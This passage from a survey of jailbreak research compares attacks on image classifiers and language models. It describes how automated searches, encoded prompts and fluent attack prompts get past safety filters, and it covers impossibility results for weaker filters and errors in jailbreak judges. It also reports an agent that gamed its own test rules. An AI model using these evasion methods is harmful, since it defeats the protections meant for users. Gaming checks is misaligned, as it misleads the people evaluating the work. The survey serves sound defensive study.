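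These calculations also treat every query as an equal and independent attempt, which makes the data look more reliable than they are, because one skilled person can account for several failures. The programs also differed. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two-stage design, and the filters did not all protect the same model.

According to a footnote in the paper, no one in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered under the two-stage design, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote concerns that design and not the final version, but it means that when a bounty program finds no universal jailbreak, the participants may have lacked the skill or tools to find one.

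Disguising a prompt also reduces the model's capabilities less than it used to. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated attack, got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed filter while reducing the model's capabilities by less than 5%. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) summarizes a preliminary analysis by Anthropic, which found that probes may resist this attack better than filters that work on the text.

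### Known jailbreaks against six filters

Much of the published evidence for filters comes from attacks that were not designed to evade them. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten known jailbreak methods on seven language models, checked the prompts and answers with six filters, and found that nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter.

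Without a filter, the attack method TAP got harmful answers from Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, 98% of the time. Meta's filter, LlamaGuard, missed 8% of these attempts at both the prompt and the answer stage, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed 1%. But GradSafe, a filter that examines a language model's gradients, missed every attempt made with another attack method.

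Xin and colleagues also measured false alarms, using 417 plainly harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on the same topics.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard was among the best filters at catching jailbreaks, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so its detection rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. The other filters' false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about the history of bombs. A system that blocked whatever any of the six filters flagged would combine their false alarms, and PromptGuard alone would make it block every harmless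 prompt.

The attacks in this study were designed to work against the language models, and Xin and colleagues did not adapt them to the filters. They therefore correspond to Carlini and Wagner's attacker who doesn't know about the detector. The detector that added an extra class to a digit classifier caught 98.5% of that attacker's attempts, but none once the attacker adapted. The study shows that many reported attack success rates would be much lower against a complete product, but it can't show how well the filters would work against someone who tests prompts on them first.

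### When the filter is weaker than the model

A filter has to use much less computation than the model it guards, or it would add too much cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this limits what any outside filter can achieve. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

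A puzzle might be to start with 2 and square ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can use a shortcut. They compute (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, which leaves 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use a number too large for anyone else to factor, so everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and more computers don't help.

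In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits. The attacker then uses these digits in place of the random numbers a text generator would use to choose words, so the result reads like a harmless prompt. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

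The result depends on several assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't see its weights or internal computations.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to hide the digits.
- Time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved.
- The model is one that the researchers constructed, and it looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds.

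The first of these describes many real filters, but the last describes no known product, which limits what follows from the theorem. The theorem shows that there are models that no filter with fewer resources than the model can protect. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents this more broadly, as proof that any such filter will always be vulnerable, but a particular filter might still protect a particular model. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter ought to work whatever model is behind it, and that weaknesses that look contrived have led to real losses. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

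The final version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) adds some small experiments. An 8-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. When the researchers encoded the same prompts in simple ways that a capable model can undo, it let through between 66% and 88%. This supports the idea that attackers can exploit work that the filter doesn't do. The experiments don't test the theorem, since they used ordinary codes, and a prompt that gets past the filter may still fail to draw a harmful answer from the model.

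For answers, Ball and colleagues prove a separate result that applies even to filters stronger than the model, but it assumes that nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain groups of customers. Instructions for making a weapon are different, because an amateur can use them only if they are readable, and if the model writes them out plainly, a filter can read them too.

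Neither theorem covers a filter that reads the model's internal activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to draw on the model's internals, and the probe in Anthropic's newer system does this with very little computation. Even the model in their proof has to unlock the hidden request before it can carry it out, and from then on its activations depend on the request's content. A probe could in principle detect such a request, if it has been trained to recognize the activations that requests of that kind produce.

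## Searching over text instead of pixels

An attacker has to find text that gets past a filter, whether the filter examines prompts, answers or activations. Attackers can't change words by tiny amounts, as they can with pixels, and in 2023 some researchers thought this might make language models easier to defend than image classifiers. That now seems much less likely, because attackers have since found better ways to search.

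### Why an attacker can't nudge a word

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does arithmetic on it much as an image classifier does on pixels. Image files are discrete too, with 256 levels per color, but neighboring levels are so close that an attacker can compute with fractions and round at the end. Tokens have no such order, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 can be unrelated.

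An attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for the embeddings, but following it usually leads to a point between words. Suppose embeddings had only one dimension, with the current word at 0 and the nearest alternative at 1, and the attacker wanted to lower this loss:

loss = (x − 0.2)²

At 0 the loss is 0.04 and its slope is −0.4, so gradient descent would move toward 1. Moving to 0.2 would reduce the loss to zero, but there is no word at 0.2. Swapping in the word at 1 raises the loss to 0.64.

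Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that replacing a single word can drastically alter what a text means, and that people notice every changed word, although they overlook tiny changes to thousands of pixels. Replacing every word with a neighbor in embedding space doesn't help, because the result is often ungrammatical. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report a further difficulty with large language models, which is that small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior greatly and unpredictably. They call gradient-based attacks on text "still unreliable".

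### How many strings there are

Suppose an attacker can fill 20 positions with any of 100,000 tokens. The number of possible strings is

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

Nobody can test them all, but an attacker can start with one string and change one token at a time. The number of possible changes is then

20 × 99,999 ≈ 2 million

Testing every swap before making the best one would still take 2 million queries per step.

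Searching over text is hard mainly because the gradient gives only a rough idea of which swaps are worth testing, not because there are so many possible strings. A CIFAR-10 image has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants if each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, yet attackers easily find adversarial ones because they can use one gradient computation to work out which way to move all 3,072 values at once.

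Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses gradients to choose candidate token replacements, then tests them on the model. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens. By comparison, Athalye used 100 gradient computations to alter a photo of a cat so that a classifier labeled it guacamole.

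### Early attacks on text classifiers

An attacker who allows only synonyms has far fewer swaps to test. With at most 50 synonyms for each of 20 words, there are at most 1,000 single-word swaps instead of 2 million. Researchers first used this idea against ordinary text classifiers, such as programs that label film reviews as positive or negative.

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection and needs only the classifier's scores:

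1. Make 60 copies of a review and replace one word in each with a near-synonym that fits the context.
2. Score each copy by the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.
3. Combine pairs of copies word by word, choosing high-scoring copies more often, and replace one more word in each result.
4. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, or until the label changes.

The genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of reviews while changing an average of 14.7% of the words. Making one replacement after another, without a population of copies, succeeded on only 52%. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the genetic algorithm succeeded 70% of the time. The sentences it could change averaged nine words, so it had few replacements to choose from.

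As a defense, the researchers also added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training data and trained a new classifier. It classified almost all of those reviews correctly but resisted new attacks no better than the old one. This is weak evidence against adversarial training for text, because the added reviews were a fixed set made against the old classifier, whereas Mądry and colleagues had generated new examples at every training step.

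In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), Jin, Jin and colleagues proposed a more direct search called TextFooler. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the correct label's score falls. It then replaces words, starting with the most influential, with synonyms that keep the sentence grammatical and similar in meaning. The table shows its results against BERT, a Google language model that the researchers had adapted for classification.

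| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News items | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

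Text is easier to attack than images in that there is less to measure. A photograph can have 268,203 pixel values, but a long film review has only 215 words. TextFooler needed five to eight queries per word.

Attackers soon managed without scores as well. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a label-only method that resembles the Boundary Attack. The method replaces words at random until the label changes, then works back toward the original text.

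Synonyms were enough for all these attackers because they only had to vary an original text while roughly keeping its meaning. A jailbreaker has no original text to stay close to and so has to search a much larger space.

### The hypothesis that search costs would protect text

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) asked whether defenses that had failed for images might be useful for text, because this larger search requires more computation. They estimated that GCG required 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. They tried versions of three familiar defenses on small open-weight models.

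The first was a detector based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p over all tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave each token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10. If every token had a probability of 0.001%, it is 100,000. GCG produces strings that look like gibberish, and the filter caught at least 99% of them on all five models.

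Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and had GCG minimize a combined loss:

total = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × perplexity loss

Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors by using a combined objective and changing the images only slightly more, but GCG could not satisfy both parts of such an objective at once. At the largest α for which the attack was still useful, only 20% of its strings got past a version of the filter that checks ten tokens at a time. This filter also flagged about one in eleven ordinary prompts, which is too many for a company to block every prompt it flags.

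The second defense had another language model paraphrase each prompt before the main model received it. On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no attack string. But the researchers also showed that GCG could undermine this defense, at least for a white-box attacker, who could use the paraphraser's weights to make it reproduce an attack string word for word.

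The third defense was adversarial training, which Jain and colleagues could carry out only in a weakened form. Researchers training image classifiers can create new adversarial examples in fewer than ten gradient steps, while generating a single GCG string could take hours. The team therefore trained on human-written attacks, and GCG still succeeded about 95% of the time.

"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" concluded that filtering and paraphrasing might be more useful for text than similar defenses had been for images. It also proposed limiting how many times an attacker can evaluate the model, since a perturbation limit makes little sense for prompts. The conclusion about defenses depended on the search methods available in 2023, and the paper acknowledged that much better ones would put language models back in the same position as image classifiers.

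These results also illustrate Carlini's worry in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that text may be easier to defend but its defenses are much harder to evaluate. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had already given evidence for this by setting up cases in which an adversarial text was certain to exist and showing that the best attacks of the time failed to find it. GCG's failure against the perplexity filter could therefore mean that the filter was strong or that GCG was too weak to test it.

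### Searching with only samples and scores

Some image attacks don't need a gradient for the input, so they also work on text. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports that random search, the method behind Square Attack, also worked on 2024 chat models. Zeroth-order optimization has a counterpart for text in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) proved in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* that a common zeroth-order estimator is identical to a standard reinforcement learning formula for a one-step task.

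The derivation starts with a distribution π that gives each possible input x a probability. Its settings, θ, determine which inputs are likely. If f(x) is the score of an input, the average score is

J = sum over all x of π(x) × f(x)

Changing θ changes the probabilities and leaves the scores alone. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of its logarithm, so

gradient of J = average over random draws of f(x) × gradient of log π(x)

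Subtracting a fixed baseline b from every score doesn't change this average, because probabilities add up to 1 and any increase in some of them has to come from others. This gives the REINFORCE formula:

gradient of J = average of [f(x) − b] × gradient of log π(x)

For an image, let θ be the current image and let each draw be θ + μu, where u is a random pattern from a bell curve and μ is a small step. The gradient of log π is then u / μ. With the current image's score as the baseline, each draw contributes

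[f(θ + μu) − f(θ)] / μ × u

This is the random-direction estimate that image attackers use, in the same form as AutoZOOM's.

REINFORCE doesn't use the slope of f, so x doesn't have to be a number. For example, if a distribution gives "red" with probability p and "blue" with probability 1 − p, and their scores are 0.2 and 0.6, the average score changes by 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 per unit of p. Someone who can only draw words and see their scores can estimate this rate. At p = 0.5, the slope of log π is 1/p = 2 for "red" and −1/(1 − p) = −2 for "blue".

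| Word drawn | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | (0.2 − 0.4) × 2 = −0.4 |
| Blue | 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 | (0.6 − 0.4) × (−2) = −0.4 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With the baseline, drawing either word shifts the probabilities in the right direction, whereas without it, someone who drew only "red" would wrongly make "red" more likely. Lowering p, the probability of "red", from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the average score from 0.40 to 0.48. The probabilities can change smoothly even though there are no intermediate words between the two.

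The exact equivalence holds for continuous inputs such as images, but only the more general REINFORCE formula applies to words. Words have no central point θ whose score could serve as the baseline. An average of recent scores can be the baseline instead, and Qiu and colleagues found that such an average also improved zeroth-order optimization.

None of this limits how many draws a search needs. If one string in a million scores above zero, finding the first takes a million draws on average, and the searcher learns nothing from the failures. Attackers reduce the problem by having a language model write the candidates and by using scores that reward partial success. When Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against one defense, scores stayed uniformly low at first, then rose quickly once a few attempts had partly worked.

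### Cheaper and stronger searches

By October 2025, searching over text no longer had to take many queries. Nasr and colleagues tested a black-box attack in which a language model revised earlier attempts at prompt injection. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. GCG used its 256,000 evaluations for a different task, so comparing the two figures doesn't give an exact measure of progress, but defenders can't count on the need for a hundred queries to stop an attacker.

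Attack prompts written by a language model are also fluent, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. The filter's success in 2023 was therefore evidence only about attacks that produce gibberish, which attackers no longer needed. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking later used automated search to get past deployed filters too.

White-box search has also improved, partly because AI agents now do some of the research. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent received the code and results of 33 earlier attack methods. It repeatedly proposed a new method, programmed it and tested it within a fixed computing budget. The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that works as a safety filter. The best earlier method got 47.5% of 40 harmful requests past the filter. The agent's best method got 80% past it, and a separate run reached 75%. The researchers chose the best version from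 each run by its results on those same 40 requests. This probably inflates the agent's scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

In a second experiment, the agent developed methods for making three small models produce random tokens. The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82%.

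*Claudini* shows that much better searches were possible, which answers the question Jain and colleagues left open, at least for attackers who have the weights. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known ideas. Without the library of earlier methods, the agent's lowest loss on one of the small models was 2.12 instead of 0.12. In one run, after the agent ran out of legitimate improvements, it began to game its own test, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. This didn't help on new requests. The experiments used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which stronger models have since replaced, and the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

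Carlini's concern about evaluation has held up better, though automation is reducing the problem. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automatically tests defenses against prompt injection, using only whether each attempt succeeded as feedback. It tries the same injected text on several user requests and counts the successes, which turns yes-or-no answers into a graded score. Ilyas and colleagues had done something similar with 50 noisy copies of an image.

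When a filter called PIGuard protected an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, it stopped every attack in a static test set, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Progent, a defense that restricts the agent's actions, performed about as well against AutoDojo as it had on the static set. Automated searches can thus expose some weak defenses that static tests miss, but they can't yet establish how weak a defense is. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against PIGuard between 49% and 71% of the time, though on other models and a different selection of tasks.

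### People compared with automated search

Simple programs have long beaten people at attacking image classifiers. Whether they also beat people at attacking language models has depended on the year and on how researchers compared the two.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants at 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. The gap may partly reflect who chose to automate and on which challenges. The paper also cites AIRTBench, a 2025 project which found that the best models could solve up to 61% of 70 black-box challenges on their own and were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on some difficult ones.

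Nasr and colleagues reached a different result in October 2025. They compared their automated search with participants in a prize competition on 29 prompt injection scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries each. But up to several hundred people attempted a scenario, and the search had one run at it. If each of 200 people had only a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

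1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The gap between the search and individual people was much smaller. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two. People may have tried harder on some scenarios than on others. The competition therefore shows that a large group of people finds weaknesses that one automated run misses, but it gives little reason to think that a typical person does better than the search.

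In October 2026, Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reported that Anthropic's automated system outperformed human participants in all but one of its tests. The system found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours. But Anthropic, unlike an outsider, could run the search without risking account bans.

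## Judging success by harmful content instead of a wrong label

To compare attacks, whether written by people or found by automated search, researchers have to count successes. For an image classifier, a program can do this by comparing the classifier's label with the correct one. For a language model, researchers have to decide whether each answer is harmful, and they usually leave this to another model, called a judge. The judge's mistakes can make an attack or a defense look stronger than it is.

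### Why small changes made success easy to check

A tester can only call a label wrong if they know the right one. People have labeled the photographs in a test set, but not the altered versions that an attack might produce. The perturbation limit solves this problem if it is small enough that every altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. A program can then count any other label as an error.

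Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation, because every image close to a labeled photograph is given the same label. Outside these small neighborhoods, a program cannot easily determine the right answer. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce the limit in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

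Label propagation works only if the perturbation limit is small enough, and the invalid images that Bartoldson's team found suggest that even 8/255 is sometimes too large.

### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes too small to notice. They sorted plausible attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

| What the attacker has to do | Example |
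|---|---|
| Keep the content of a particular item | Stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Hide a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Deliver a certain kind of content | Get spam or malware past a filter |
| Nothing in particular | Unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |
| Make a change that nobody can detect | No convincing case found |

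People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped. Many papers motivated their work with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, but this attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

Defenses built to withstand attacks within a limit can fail when an attacker ignores that limit. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit network from Mądry's group, which had withstood many attacks within its L-infinity limit. They fooled it on every image by changing only the background and leaving the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, with no access to the weights and a median of six queries.

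An attacker who can choose any input may not need to alter an image, because they can submit ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. A defense that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes this easier. Goodfellow disagreed with his coauthors about how much this matters. He argued that the number of errors is less important than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He also argued that a designer should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness by estimating how often attackers will submit inputs. In one comparison, a defended network was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker.

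The best argument for the limit is that it provides a necessary first test. An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a classifier that fails against small changes isn't secure against that attacker either. But Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best solutions trained directly for the limit and seemed not to help against other attacks. A good score within the limit is therefore weak evidence of how a product will fare against attackers who exceed it.

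### When new words change the meaning

Researchers who attacked text classifiers tried to keep the correct label fixed by replacing words only with synonyms. The high success rates of Alzantot's genetic algorithm and of TextFooler matter only if the altered reviews keep their original meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70.

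In one of TextFooler's successes, the original review called a film "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and the altered version called it "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which seems correct for the new text.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's rules stricter. They accepted a replacement only if a program scored both the two words and the two versions of the text as very similar, and a grammar checker found no new errors. Like TextFooler's designers, they attacked versions of the language model BERT.

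| Texts | Meaning preserved, original rules | Meaning preserved, strict rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

So most of the original success depended on replacements that the stricter rules exclude. Those rules probably also exclude some harmless rewordings, so the last column doesn't show that BERT resists every change that preserves meaning. The column covers only single-word replacements, and Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would do against careful paraphrases of whole sentences.

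Differences in the rules had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had reported higher success than the genetic algorithm, but its rules allowed looser synonyms. When both attacks followed the same rules on short film reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% with the original rules), though it needed about 40 times as many queries.

The program that checks similarity is a model that can make mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that a search can end with a text that fools this checker, in which case the classifier may have been right to change its answer. A search for jailbreaks can likewise end with a text that fools the judge.

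### What makes an answer harmful

In a jailbreak, the meaning of the answer matters, not the meaning of the prompt, because the developer forbids certain kinds of answers. Whether an answer is harmful depends on how detailed and correct it is, and on what the person asking could easily have found elsewhere.

Definitions of harmful content also differ between developers and between legal systems. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that a widely used test set includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Because no definition of harm is valid everywhere, they propose measuring how hard it is to make a model depart from its developer's intentions, using only requests that nearly all developers prohibit. This makes comparisons fairer, but it leaves out the borderline requests on which filters are most likely to make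 mistakes.

Early tests often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one jailbreak with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built a judge that also considers whether an answer would help the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

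Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing gets rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, and scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that doesn't refuse but has no content.

Souly and colleagues checked several judges against human ratings of 1,361 answers. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of jailbreaks matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

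| Judge | Average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for typical refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with written rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases inflated the scores and also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, which suggests that jailbreaks that are good at preventing refusals often make the answers worse.

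### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT asks whether an answer is convincing, and a convincing answer can still be wrong. Few testers have the expertise to check instructions for a weapon, and nobody wants to try them out. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, applied eight published jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were correct. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

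tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The second accuracy counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally solves 94% of a set of math problems and a jailbreak lowers this to 47%, the tax is (94 − 47) / 94, or 50%.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and a jailbreak's success at preventing refusals didn't predict it. The least damaging jailbreaks restored nearly all of the models' ability, so learning to refuse couldn't account for the whole loss. Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training by rewriting math problems to mention harmful subjects. Some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

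That study compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the tax was no lower for larger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found the opposite for newer models. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its longest reasoning, lost 7.7%. Most of these jailbreaks disguised the request in a code, which weaker models often failed to decipher. The two studies used different jailbreaks and different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

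The tax hasn't disappeared. Averaged over all the Claude models, it was 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task that Opus 4.6 carried out as an agent, the tax from some of the jailbreaks averaged 40%. But the paper advises developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe, and the difference between Haiku and Opus supports that advice.

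### How a judge's errors add up

Even a fairly accurate judge can report a misleading success rate when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 20, or 2%, are truly harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- Harmful answers flagged: 90% of 20 = 18
- Harmless answers flagged: 5% of 980 = 49

The judge flags 67 answers, giving a measured success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of its flags are mistakes.

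Someone who knows both error rates can work backward:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers instead of 5%, the estimate rises to 3.1%, and if it flags 6%, the estimate falls to 0.8%. A tester would have to check many harmless answers by hand to tell these cases apart.

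Judges' measured error rates vary widely. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. One was HarmBench's classifier, which was trained for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short instruction.

| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% |
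| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% |

Almost any defense would look excellent with the last judge. Gao didn't tune the instructions, and larger models would probably do better, so the table is more a reason to check a judge before relying on it than evidence about all judges.

Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the share of flags that are correct. This works only if that share comes from answers like those under test. By Gao's figures, about 45% of the 596 answers were harmful, and HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the rest. If only 2% of an attack's answers were harmful, the same classifier would give it a success rate of 17.6%. Multiplying by 83.5%, the share of correct flags among the 596 answers, lowers this to 14.7%, about seven times the true rate.

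A judge's errors also depend on the attack and the model. Beyer and colleagues ran StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier on more than five million answers and found that the two differed by up to 25% on particular attacks. A 10-point gap between two attacks may therefore come from the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. On average, four judges were only slightly better than chance at telling harmful answers from harmless ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Changing the judges' thresholds didn't help. This is partly because people labeled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so the sample left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The labelers also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. Souly and colleagues had asked how useful an answer was,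 so two careful groups could label the same answer differently.

### Searching until the judge makes a mistake

Many attacks keep trying until the judge flags an answer. With the judge from the example, each attempt has a 6.7% chance of a flag. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one flag in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.933¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

The researcher would report near-perfect success, but the first flagged answer is harmful only 27% of the time. An attack that never produced a harmful answer would appear almost as successful, because the 5% false-alarm rate alone gives a 99.4% chance of at least one flag.

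*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in practice. The Best-of-N attack, which samples up to 10,000 answers per request, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction for false flags. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. In the example, five flagged answers would include at least one that is harmful about 79% of the time. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking flagged answers by hand, especially for attacks that make many attempts.

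An attack that uses the judge's score to choose its next step keeps any change that raises the score, whether the answer became more harmful or the judge scored it wrongly. When harmful answers are hard to obtain and the judge's mistakes are easy to trigger, the search will mostly find mistakes. TextFooler's search could similarly exploit the program that checked its synonyms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed.

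These errors mislead researchers more than they help criminals, because criminals need content that works. They can also make a defense look better than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that a safety filter resembling the judge may get a near-perfect score without being effective. Suppose the filter blocks exactly what the judge in the example would flag. The reported success rate falls from 6.7% to zero, but the two harmful answers that the judge missed still reach the attacker.

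Beyer and colleagues also present reasons to keep using imperfect judges. Language is ambiguous, people can't read millions of answers, and judges have improved as definitions of success have become stricter. They compare this to image generation, which advanced quickly even though its standard measures often didn't match human perception. The comparison is limited because anyone can see that a generated picture has improved, while a defense's worst failure may be an answer nobody has found yet.

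### Whether the new problem is harder

Rando and colleagues see judging as only one of the reasons why problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

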